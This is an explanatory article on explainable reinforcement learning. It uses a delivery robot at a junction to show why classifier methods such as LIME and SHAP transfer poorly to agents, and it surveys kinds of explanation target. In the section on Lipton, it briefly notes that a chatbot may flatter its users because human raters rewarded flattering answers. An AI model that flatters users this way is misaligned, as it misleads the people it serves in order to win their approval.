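# Explaining reinforcement learning and interactive learning systems

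## Three ways machines learn, with a worked example

Machine learning is the practice of building software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Such software often works well but is hard to understand, especially if it contains a neural network, a large set of connected, simple numerical units whose settings mean little to a human reader. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to give people usable explanations of why these systems act as they do. Much of its early work dealt with systems that label an input, such as a scan labelled "tumour". A newer branch, explainable reinforcement learning, deals with systems that learn by acting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in this branch. Other systems learn from a person who teaches them and watches them change.

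These systems differ in what data they use, who supplies it and what counts as success. These differences also determine what an explanation can be checked against.

### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict labels from examples that come with the right answer. A hospital might gather ten thousand scans and have radiologists label each one "tumour" or "no tumour". A training algorithm then adjusts the model a little at a time until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The data are pairs of inputs and labels. People supply the labels or take them from records such as biopsy results, and they normally finish before training starts. Developers judge the model by how well its outputs match the labels on scans they kept out of training. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier.

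Labels can be wrong, and radiologists disagree, but someone can check a disputed label by pulling up the scan, looking at the mark and ordering a biopsy. Calling one patient's scan clear also does not change which scan comes next.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns from numerical rewards instead of being given the right answers. It repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. The record of this experience is its data, so the agent's actions partly determine what data it gets. A robot that never enters a certain room, for example, collects no data about it. The designer supplies the reward function, the rule that scores what happens after each action, and the agent succeeds if its total reward over time is high.

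A reward is a much weaker signal than a label. It measures how well the chosen action turned out, but not whether another would have done better. The agent can find that out only by trying other actions, including some that currently look worse, which researchers call exploration. Rewards may also come late. A chess program that receives +1 for a win and nothing before the end has to work out which of its forty moves contributed to the win. A designer who tries to help by rewarding captures as well may end up with a program that earns a high reward by capturing pieces but loses games.

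The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. Saulières defines it with four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function p, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. A state is a list of features, such as a robot's position and battery charge. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include everything from the past that still matters.

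A policy, π in the formulas, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s). One run under a policy leaves a trajectory, the states, actions and rewards in order:

s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, s₂, …

The return from time t is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones often counting for less:

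Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. At γ = 1 it adds the full 10.

Chance plays a part in most environments, so the same policy can collect different returns from the same state. Two averages deal with this, both on the assumption that the agent follows π afterwards:

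Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V is the expected return from a state. Q, the Q-value, is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy from then on. V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a). Q is more useful for understanding a choice because it also gives a value for the actions the agent didn't take.

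An agent does not start out with these values. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, estimates them from experience by repeating a single update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The sum r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward to the highest current Q-value in the next state, discounted by γ. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the Q-values of the best possible policy. The agent can then act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

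With a few hundred states, the Q-values fit in a table that anyone can read. If the states are camera images, there are too many to list, so developers train a neural network to approximate the Q-values, as in the Deep Q-Network, an algorithm from 2015. People can still inspect the Q-values, but they can't easily see how the network computes them from a state.

### Interactive learning

In interactive learning, a person repeatedly gives labels, demonstrations, corrections or ratings and sees the system change in response. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately after each input, in one respect, and by a small amount. One of its examples is Crayons, a program that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003. A user with no background in machine learning paints a few strokes on a photograph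 to mark a hand as foreground and the rest as background. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and immediately shows how the classifier would divide the whole image. The user sees mistakes along the edge of the hand, paints more strokes there, and checks the new result.

The data are a person's inputs, which the person chooses in response to what the system last did. Success is harder to define, but it is roughly behaviour that the person is content with, and the person's goals may change. Amershi and colleagues report that students who built gesture-controlled musical instruments with a program called Wekinator sometimes changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where people can judge the output only by subjective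 and perhaps inconsistent preferences.

Interactive learning is an arrangement between a person and a learner, not a separate kind of algorithm, and the learner can be a classifier or an agent. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) gives minimal conditions for the robot case: a robot and a person interact, the robot gets better at a task because of it, and each influences what the other does next. A robot that uses a sentiment classifier (software that judges from people's words whether they are pleased) meets these conditions if it trains the classifier during the conversation, on what people say in response to its actions, but not if it merely uses a ready-made one. By the same test, a robot that learns from recorded demonstrations after the demonstrator has left is not learning interactively.

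*Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) distinguishes two related approaches by who controls the learning process. In active learning the system controls it and asks a person for labels, while in machine teaching a human expert controls it. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the interactive approach back to query learning, in which an algorithm learns an unknown concept by putting questions to a source of answers.

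Baraka and colleagues find four main teaching signals in the literature: demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. A receptionist teaching a delivery robot to get around a building could use any of them. She can demonstrate a route by driving the robot along it with a joystick, which gives the robot a complete example to copy, but only for the situations she thought to show. She can correct the robot as it drives by steering it away from a doorway. In the formal terms of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a demonstration does not depend on any earlier trajectory, whereas a correction is a change that improves an imperfect one. She can evaluate a bad run by pressing a thumbs-down button, which takes almost no effort but doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. Or she can rank two runs by watching both and picking the better one, which helps when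 she cannot put a number on quality but helps little when the runs are much alike.

Her judgements can even replace the written reward function. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) surveys many methods in which the agent uses supervised learning to model the rewards its teacher would give. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to get high scores from that reward model, so one system combines all three kinds of learning. Chatbot developers do much the same with human ratings of text.

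A teacher also needs information back from the learner. Metz and colleagues place messages from person to agent under interactive machine learning, and messages from agent to person under explainable AI. They argue that people can follow an explanation of a model only after someone has filtered or simplified it, which limits how accurately it describes the model.

### A delivery robot at a junction

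Now suppose the building's managers do without the receptionist and train the robot by reinforcement learning alone. The robot stands at a junction with a parcel. The route through the lobby takes 2 steps and the route through the service corridor takes 5. The reward function gives +10 for delivery, −1 for each step and −20 for a collision. A collision does not end the run, and the robot still delivers the parcel. Later rewards count in full, so γ = 1. In a busy lobby, the robot has a 0.2 chance of one collision. It has no chance of a collision in an empty lobby or in the corridor.

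At the junction only one feature of the state matters, whether the lobby is busy or empty. The corridor always returns 10 − 5 = 5. An empty lobby returns 10 − 2 = 8. A busy lobby returns 8 if all goes well and 8 − 20 = −12 if the robot hits someone, so on average it returns

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 6.4 − 2.4 = 4.

| Lobby | Q(lobby) | Q(corridor) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4 | 5 | corridor |
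| Empty | 8 | 5 | lobby |

The best policy takes the corridor when the lobby is busy and the lobby when it is empty. Under that policy, V is 5 in the busy state and 8 in the empty state. The choice is close in the busy state: the routes would tie if the chance of a collision were 0.15, since the lobby would then return 8 − 0.15 × 20 = 5, or if the managers had set the penalty at 15 instead of 20.

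The robot isn't given these probabilities and has to learn from runs. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the choice of route as one action and the total for the run as its reward. No further choice follows, so the term for the next state is zero. All estimates start at 0, and α = 0.1. The first run through the busy lobby goes well, and the estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (8 − 0) = 0.8. The second ends in a collision, and the estimate falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−12 − 0.8) = −0.48. Over many runs, with α shrinking, the estimate settles at 4. If α stays at 0.1, the estimate keeps swinging around 4, typically by nearly 2 points, which is enough for recent luck alone to put the lobby ahead of the corridor from time to time.

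The final Q-value also contains less information than the experience used to compute it. A lobby that took 6 steps and had no collisions would have the same Q-value of 4.

One busy morning, a visitor sees the trained robot avoid the lobby and take the longer route down the corridor. Several explanations for this are true. The lobby was busy. The robot would have lost an average of 4 points to collisions there, which outweighs the 3 steps it would have saved. The managers also set the collision penalty at 20, and anything under 15 would have sent the robot through the lobby.

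A doctor who doubts the tumour classifier's output can at least check it against the label, but the robot's records contain no label. For this run they list a busy lobby, a turn into the corridor, five step penalties, a delivery and a return of 5. They omit whether the corridor was the correct action and what the lobby would have returned that morning. Even knowing the lobby's return would not show which action was better. On four busy mornings out of five it would have been 8, so anyone who scored the robot's choices by how the other route would have turned out would mark the corridor as a mistake 80 per cent of the time, although it is the better choice on average.

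We could not check an explanation of a real robot's choice against a table of Q-values like this one, which exists only because the example stipulates the chance of a collision. In a real building nobody knows that chance, and the robot's own estimates are part of what the visitor is asking about. Even exact Q-values would show only whether the corridor was the better choice, not why this robot took it. Imagine a second robot that learned to take the corridor every morning because, during its training, the lobby was busy every morning and at no other time. On the day of the visit, both robots turn at the same junction and collect the same return of 5. "Because the lobby was busy" is a true explanation of the first robot's turn but a false one of the second's, even though the records of the two runs are identical.

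## Why explanation methods were built for classifiers

Researchers designed most explanation methods for a trained model that takes one input and returns one label, and neither of the two robots at the junction fits that setting. Some researchers chose the setting deliberately. Lipton (2016) sets reinforcement learning and interactive learning aside in the introduction to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In that paper, which became a standard reference, he found that researchers mean several different things when they call a model interpretable.

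Lipton left out other kinds of learning because he thought they would get in the way of comparing linear models with deep neural networks, both of which predict an output from an input. A dispute over these models had drawn him to the subject. Many researchers preferred linear models on the grounds that people can interpret them. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can look up how much each input counts. This is harder to look up in a deep network, which passes its inputs through many layers of units. For robots, Lipton referred readers to a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa on how people interpret a robot's movements. In the revised version of 2018, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added another reason, which was "the current primacy of supervised learning in real-world applications".

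He concluded that the answer depends on what "interpretable" means. If it means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs can do worse than a compact network. If it means that each weight makes sense by itself, linear models can mislead. For example, in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Linear models are clearly better only if "interpretable" means that someone can prove how training will turn out. All these definitions concern how a model gets from input to output or how training produced the model, not what happens in the world after the output.

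### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Few developers wanted to give up deep networks, so much of the effort went into post hoc explanation, which means explaining a trained model that wasn't designed to be readable. Three methods became especially common.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a classifier's output is most sensitive to. The software calculates how fast the classifier's score for one label, say "tumour", would change if each pixel changed slightly, then shades the image accordingly. Lipton warns that the map holds only for that exact image, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

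LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. To explain the label a model assigned to a photograph, LIME makes many copies with some patches blanked out and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation, because they show which patches pushed the output towards the label. The result depends on how the software cuts the image into patches, and Lipton asks in his revised article who can say which settings are correct when nobody has defined what the explanation should achieve.

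SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants an average repayment chance of 60 per cent, and gives one applicant 20 per cent. SHAP divides the 40-point difference between her income and her debts. Given only her income, the model's average prediction would be 50. Given only her debts, it would be 40. Adding income first therefore lowers the prediction by 10 points (60 to 50), while adding it after debts lowers it by 20 (40 to 20). The average over both orders is −15 points for income. The same calculation gives −25 for debts, and the two add up to the full −40. With more features, the average covers every possible order.

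All three methods need an input with identifiable parts and a single output to explain. They also need a model that doesn't change. LIME and SHAP may query it hundreds of times for one explanation, and the results can be combined only if they all come from the same model. SHAP also needs a collection of ordinary cases, such as a bank's past applicants, to estimate the model's average prediction when a feature's value is unknown.

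### Benchmarks, loans and the law

Classifiers were also easier to experiment on. A researcher could test a new method by downloading a labelled image collection and a trained network. Labelled data also made it possible to plant a known flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME highlighted the snow. To do the same with an agent, a researcher has to build or borrow a simulator, train the agent in it, and repeat the runs because their results vary by chance. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) blame the shortage of work on agents on technical obstacles: rewards arrive late, it is hard to tell which action produced them, and the data do not meet the usual statistical assumptions.

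The standard cases in the literature were loans and diagnoses. Lipton's revised article opens with a rejected loan applicant, who might want to know the reasons so as to make a stronger application next time or contest a false premise. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a kind of linear model. In the best-known medical case, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients might lose the care that had kept them alive.

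People usually cite this case to show why doctors should be able to understand a model, but it also shows how a prediction turns into an action. Once the hospital acts on the risk scores, it changes who gets treated and therefore the records the next model will learn from.

European law also starts from a single decision about a person. Krajna and colleagues write that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, people need not accept decisions made solely by automatic processing, and those who have agreed to such processing can ask for an explanation and contest the result. Lawyers long disputed the right to an explanation because the phrase appears in the regulation's preamble, not in its binding articles. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened this right when it held that a person refused a contract by a phone company after an automated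 credit check could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act is more explicit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

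The right in Article 86 appears to be in force already, because the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026 and the exceptions in the amended *Article 113* do not include it. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For relevant areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a person may find it hard to establish that the right covers a given system.

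Article 86 exempts AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply, where a learned controller might act continuously. The article also would not help the visitor who watched the robot turn into the corridor, because the turn was not a decision about anyone.

### Where research money and social research went

Research funding was less focused on classifiers than the methods were. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the best-known funding programme in May 2017. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states that the agency chose two kinds of problem, classifying events in multimedia data and constructing decision policies for autonomous systems, to represent classification and reinforcement learning. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eight of the eleven development teams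 worked on data analysis and six on autonomous systems, including three that worked on both.

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same title as Saulières's, write that the programme evolved from a narrower focus on supervised learning. That doesn't fit well with Gunning and Aha's account, in which the 2016 call for proposals already described the programme's challenge problems. Gunning and Aha also describe different uses for explanations in the two areas. An intelligence analyst needs to decide which flagged items to report, whereas the operator of an autonomous system reviews a finished mission to decide what to delegate next time. Yet several existing techniques the programme hoped to build on, including LIME and methods for visualising the layers of an image network, came from work on classifiers.

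Social scientists who studied opaque algorithms, like the engineers, focused largely on classifiers. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: a company or state may keep an algorithm secret, most people lack the training to read code, and even experts may be unable to follow a model that weighs thousands of features at once, because people do not reason that way. Burrell drew these forms from what she called mechanisms of classification and ranking, such as credit scoring, search engines and fraud detection. She closely examined two models, a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

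All three forms can also affect an agent, but an agent may be hard to explain even when none of them applies. The delivery robot's table of Q-values has only four numbers, and any visitor could read it if the managers pinned it to the wall. But the visitor still couldn't tell whether the busy lobby scores lower because it is dangerous or because it is slow.

### What does not carry over to agents

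| | Classifier | Reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an output | Usually outside the model's task | Part of the task, and may appear many steps later |
| Where the next input comes from | A fixed source, by assumption | Partly from the agent's own last action |
| What makes an output right | A label for that input | The return it leads to |
| The model during use | Usually fixed | May still be learning |

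The delay matters because the reasons for an action often lie in what happens after it. The corridor adds three steps and avoids collisions, and these are the only considerations for or against it. Both come after the robot has left the junction, so a list of what its sensors detected as it turned includes neither.

An agent's inputs also depend on its policy. Krajna and colleagues note that this breaks the common assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each example is drawn separately from one unchanging source. This directly affects explanation methods. SHAP fills in unknown features from ordinary cases, but which states are ordinary for a robot depends on where its policy takes it. LIME tests altered inputs, some of which may be states the agent has never been in. For example, the robot that trained in a building where the lobby was busy every morning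 never saw an empty lobby at that time of day. LIME can still present it with one and record which way it turns. No reward from such a morning shaped that response, so it may be little more than an accident of training.

The reward function is a further source of reasons, and it is not among the inputs at all. Suppose the managers halve the collision penalty from 20 to 10 and retrain the robot. The busy lobby now returns

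0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (8 − 10) = 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.

The corridor still returns 5, so taking the lobby is now the better action. The choice has changed even though every input, including the junction, the parcel and the crowd, is the same as before, so no ranking of the inputs, however accurate, can explain why.

Finally, the system may still be learning when someone asks about it. Suppose the robot currently estimates the busy lobby at 4.6 and the corridor at 5, with a learning rate of 0.1. It takes the corridor, except when it tries the lobby to explore. One crossing without a collision raises the lobby's estimate to 4.6 + 0.1 × (8 − 4.6) = 4.94, and a second raises it to about 5.25. The robot then prefers the lobby. An explanation given before those crossings accurately described a policy that the robot no longer follows. Interactive learning is meant to produce such changes. Each time a user of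 Crayons paints a new stroke, the program replaces the classifier she has just inspected.

These contrasts have exceptions. Many developers switch learning off before they deploy an agent, and some companies retrain their classifiers every day. A classifier's outputs can also change its future inputs, as with the pneumonia model. But explaining an agent requires checking each of these complications, which people explaining a classifier can often ignore.

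### Is a policy just a classifier over actions?

A serious objection is that a trained policy can be treated as a classifier. It takes a state and returns one of a fixed set of actions, just as the tumour model takes a scan and returns a label. It is also a fixed function, so LIME and SHAP will run on it without modification. Milani and colleagues describe a large family of methods in these terms, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Researchers started borrowing classifier methods early. Although Lipton had set reinforcement learning aside, he illustrated saliency maps with one that other researchers had made for a deep Q-network.

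Much of the objection is right. LIME can even distinguish the two robots whose records were identical. If the lobby changes from busy to empty while the time stays at morning, the robot that responds to crowds switches to the lobby, while the one that learned to take the corridor every morning still takes the corridor. This difference is good evidence of why each robot turned, and it was missing from their records.

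LIME, though, finds which features of the present state the action depends on. Milani and colleagues treat this as only one of the things to explain about an agent. The others are what it does over the long run, and which experiences and parts of the decision process, such as the reward, led to its behaviour. With the penalty at 20, LIME would give all the weight to the crowd in the lobby, but with the penalty at 10 it would give the crowd none, since the robot takes the lobby whether or not it is crowded. Both results are correct, and someone who compared them would know that the policy had changed but not that the managers had changed the penalty.

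Classifiers also depend on hidden judgements about which errors are worse, as a defender of the objection could point out. A hospital that counts a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm will set up its model to flag more borderline scans, and a good explanation of a borderline result should mention this. But the hospital's weighting of errors doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumour, whereas the correct turn at the junction depends entirely on the reward function and the chances of what happens next.

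The junction is also the easiest case for treating a policy as a classifier, because a single choice determines the outcome of the run. In a longer task, each action affects which states come next. Someone could explain fifty actions accurately, one at a time, and still not know where the agent was heading.

### What Lipton expected of reinforcement learning

Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, accurate predictions on test data, does not match what they care about in practice. He thought reinforcement learning could reduce this mismatch, because an agent learns from the effects of its own actions and not only from associations in old records. He did not expect it to remove the need for explanations.

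The pneumonia case shows both the appeal and the danger of learning by acting. An agent that decided whom to treat first would eventually learn that asthma patients do badly without intensive care, which the original model could not learn from its data. But it would learn this by withholding that care from some of them. Lipton makes the general point that letting models experiment in the world has real consequences.

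He also wrote that these agents can learn causal relationships between their actions and the results. This is true within limits. A robot that tries both routes learns the result of taking each one, but not necessarily which feature of the situation makes the difference. The robot that learned to avoid the lobby in the mornings had learned a pattern that held in its training building, even though the time of day does not cause collisions.

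Lipton doubted that a change of method would solve problems such as fairness, because reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, just as supervised learning does, and people struggle to define success at all for such problems. For example, by setting the collision penalty at 20, the managers decided that hitting someone is as bad as twenty extra steps. A penalty of 10 would have sent the robot through the crowd. A person whom the robot knocked over might care more about how the managers chose the penalty than about what the robot detected at the junction.

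Lipton left agents out partly because supervised learning dominated applications, a reason that is much weaker now. Developers of language models routinely use reinforcement learning. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with rewards based on human ratings, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1, a model it had trained to reason largely by rewarding correct answers. Supervised learning is still common. Lenders score applicants with classifiers, and a language model learns to predict the next piece of text before it receives any rewards. But if a chatbot flatters its users, part of the reason may be that raters preferred flattering answers during training, which a saliency map over the words of a user's question would not reveal.

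## Deciding what needs explaining, and for whom

Someone who asks why a chatbot flatters its users may be asking about one reply, a habit across thousands of replies, or the training that produced the habit. These questions need different evidence, so it makes sense to settle on one before choosing a method. Researchers often choose the method first. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that many papers offer a formula and some attractive pictures but never establish what the explanation is for.

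They also reject the idea that one technique could serve every purpose. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had been ten years younger. She can't become younger, so an explanation meant to help her apply again should leave age out. But if she wants to contest the refusal as discrimination, she may need to know that her age affected the decision.

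### Six possible targets

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) separate the thing to be explained (the explanation target) from the information that explains it (the explanation source), a distinction they take from the philosopher Carl Hempel. When the visitor asks why the delivery robot turned into the corridor, the turn is the target, and the crowd and the collision penalty are possible sources. When a new manager asks what the robot is optimising, the collision penalty is part of the target.

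Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and found five targets in them. They argue for a sixth, the recurring behaviour. For the delivery robot, the six lead to questions like these:

- An action: why did the robot turn into the corridor at nine this morning?
- A trajectory: in the run with the collision, which step mattered most?
- A recurring behaviour: why does the robot keep taking the corridor when the lobby is busy?
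- A policy: how does the robot choose its actions in general?
- An objective: what is the robot optimising?
- The course of learning: how did the robot come to avoid the lobby?

The case for explaining recurring behaviour separately from single actions and whole policies rests on examples such as a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10 per cent of requests with *The Final Countdown*. Each of those choices is unremarkable on its own, so explaining one would not reveal the fault. A description of the whole policy would consist mostly of behaviour that is irrelevant to the fault.

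*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) instead distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, an agent navigates by signs that show directions and distances, but follows only the directions. The distances therefore don't explain the agent's turns, but they help an observer predict its return. An observer who confused explaining the behaviour with predicting the return would wrongly conclude that the distances influence the agent. Milani and colleagues warn of a similar mistake, in which users infer causation from an explanation that shows only correlation, and they ask researchers to define clearly which questions a technique can answer.

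### Why this rather than that?

Even after someone has picked a target, the question may be incomplete. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, usually the thing they expected. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

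People often leave the foil unspoken, although the right answer depends on it. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would be a reason to do either. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) stated this rule as the Difference Condition, which says that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

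Miller also reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. The visitor's question about the corridor could be any of these.

If she means "why the corridor rather than the lobby?", the average collision penalty in a busy lobby outweighs the steps saved. If she means "why the corridor this morning, when it took the lobby last night?", the answer is that the lobby was empty last night and busy this morning. The collision penalty doesn't explain the change, because it was 20 both times. She may instead have seen a robot in the next building drive straight through an equally busy lobby. The crowd doesn't explain that difference, but the managers next door might have set the penalty at 10, low enough to make the lobby the better route.

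She might also wonder why the robot didn't wait for the crowd to clear. The designers gave it only two actions at the junction, and neither was waiting, so an explanation that mentions only the crowd and the penalty wouldn't answer her question.

A foil helps to choose which of an action's causes to mention, but it does not establish what those causes are. If the visitor was watching the robot that avoids the lobby every morning, the difference that mattered between last night and today was the time of day, not the crowd.

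Philosophers disagree about whether every request for an explanation has a foil. Most authors in Miller's review think so, but Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact because they are curious how it came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben also doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and argues that traditional theories could handle the contrast even if they were.

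Either way, contrastive questions are easier to answer in practice, because the explainer needs only the difference between two cases and not every cause of one. To explain why software labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the explainer can just point out that the animal has six legs. A full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and sting. The difficulty is finding the foil. An explainer can ask for it, but software that answers a bare "why?" has to guess, perhaps from what would be normal in the situation or from where the person is looking.

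Contrastive explanations are also easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. A contrastive explanation explains the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the input that would produce a different outcome. When only two outcomes are possible, the two are nearly the same. At our junction, "It would have taken the lobby if the lobby had been empty" is both. If the building also had a lift, the smallest change that kept the robot out of the corridor might send it to the lift. An explanation based on that change would not help a visitor who had expected the robot in the lobby.

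### Expressing a behaviour as a number

A recurring behaviour is harder to point to than a single turn. Rachum and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described behaviours as tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. From this they derive four properties. A behaviour consists of actions, recurs across runs, can be stronger or weaker, and is limited to certain situations or certain kinds of action. They then define a behaviour measure as any function

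m : Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the real numbers. The function takes a policy and returns one number, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

In practice, someone can fix a set of observations and average the policy's probabilities over it. Take ten observations from the junction, all made in the morning, five with a busy lobby and five with an empty one. The measure is the average probability of taking the corridor. The trained robot always takes it when the lobby is busy and never when it is empty, so

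m(π) = (5 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.5.

The robot that avoids the lobby every morning scores 1. A robot retrained with a collision penalty of 10 takes the lobby every time and scores 0.

A robot that chose its route by tossing a coin would also score 0.5, so this measure can't tell a robot that responds to crowds from one that acts at random. A contrastive measure can. Rachum and colleagues suggest subtracting the probability of an action given one observation from its probability given another:

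m(π) = π(corridor | busy) − π(corridor | empty).

The trained robot scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The robot that always takes the corridor in the morning scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is right, because the crowd doesn't affect its choice.

These measures are based on actions rather than their consequences. The robot's score depends on how likely it is to turn into the corridor, not on how many collisions it avoids. A developer can therefore compute the score without running the robot again, and chance events during a run cannot distort it. If the policy is a neural network, the developer can also calculate how a small change to any of the network's settings would change the score. That could help trace the behaviour back to the experiences that shaped the network.

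The result depends on which observations go into the set. If the five busy observations came from mornings and the five empty ones from evenings, the robot that responds to crowds and the robot that responds to the time of day would both score 0.5. Rachum and colleagues discuss similar problems with overtaking on a motorway. One driving policy pulls out 20 metres behind the car in front and another at 10 metres, so a measure built on the 20-metre case would wrongly suggest that the second policy rarely overtakes. A policy may also act senselessly in situations it never gets into, and a measure that included those situations would count those actions. Overtaking also takes a sequence of different actions, which a simple average does not capture. Rachum and colleagues outline possible solutions but do not test them.

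*BXRL* poses a problem but does not implement an explanation method. It describes how researchers could adapt three existing methods and provides a driving simulator for testing them. In a training run there, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it sped up and crashed more often. Rachum and colleagues built a measure of this behaviour from six hand-picked situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later. They explain the change by comparing rewards, which showed that the agent gained more from speed than it lost in crashes. The behaviour measure shows how strongly the agent tends towards those actions, but explaining why is left to future methods.

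### What researchers have chosen to explain

Most research explains policies or single actions, two of the six targets. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. Rachum and colleagues pool three surveys and count 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and 3 on objectives. Their table has no row for recurring behaviours, because they found no method that lets a user name a behaviour and ask why it occurs. The two counts are not independent, since one of the three surveys is an earlier version of Saulières's.

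Saulières suspects that methods for classifiers shaped this pattern. Those methods nearly always explain either one decision or the whole model, which correspond to an action and a policy in reinforcement learning. A classifier has nothing that corresponds to a trajectory, so researchers who adapted these methods had no example to follow for explaining one. This is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

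Saulières counts more works on policies than on actions, but that result also depends on how one sorts the papers. About half of the policy-level works produce a readable policy, such as a decision tree, which a person can also use to look up the reason for a single action. Milani and colleagues classify such works as explanations of single actions. If Saulières had done the same, works on actions would outnumber works on policies by about two to one. There would still be only 13 works on sequences, so the finding that sequences are neglected is firmer.

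### Different people, different questions

Many methods also suit one audience better than others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) observes that most methods give developers detailed, task-specific information, while other users need broader information they can act on. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers need detail that helps them improve a policy, and ordinary users may do better with a short narrative.

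A useful way to sort these needs comes from Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*. They adapted it from research on animal behaviour, which asks how much intention lies behind an act such as a monkey's alarm call. Their levels apply to single decisions, and their own example is a self-driving car:

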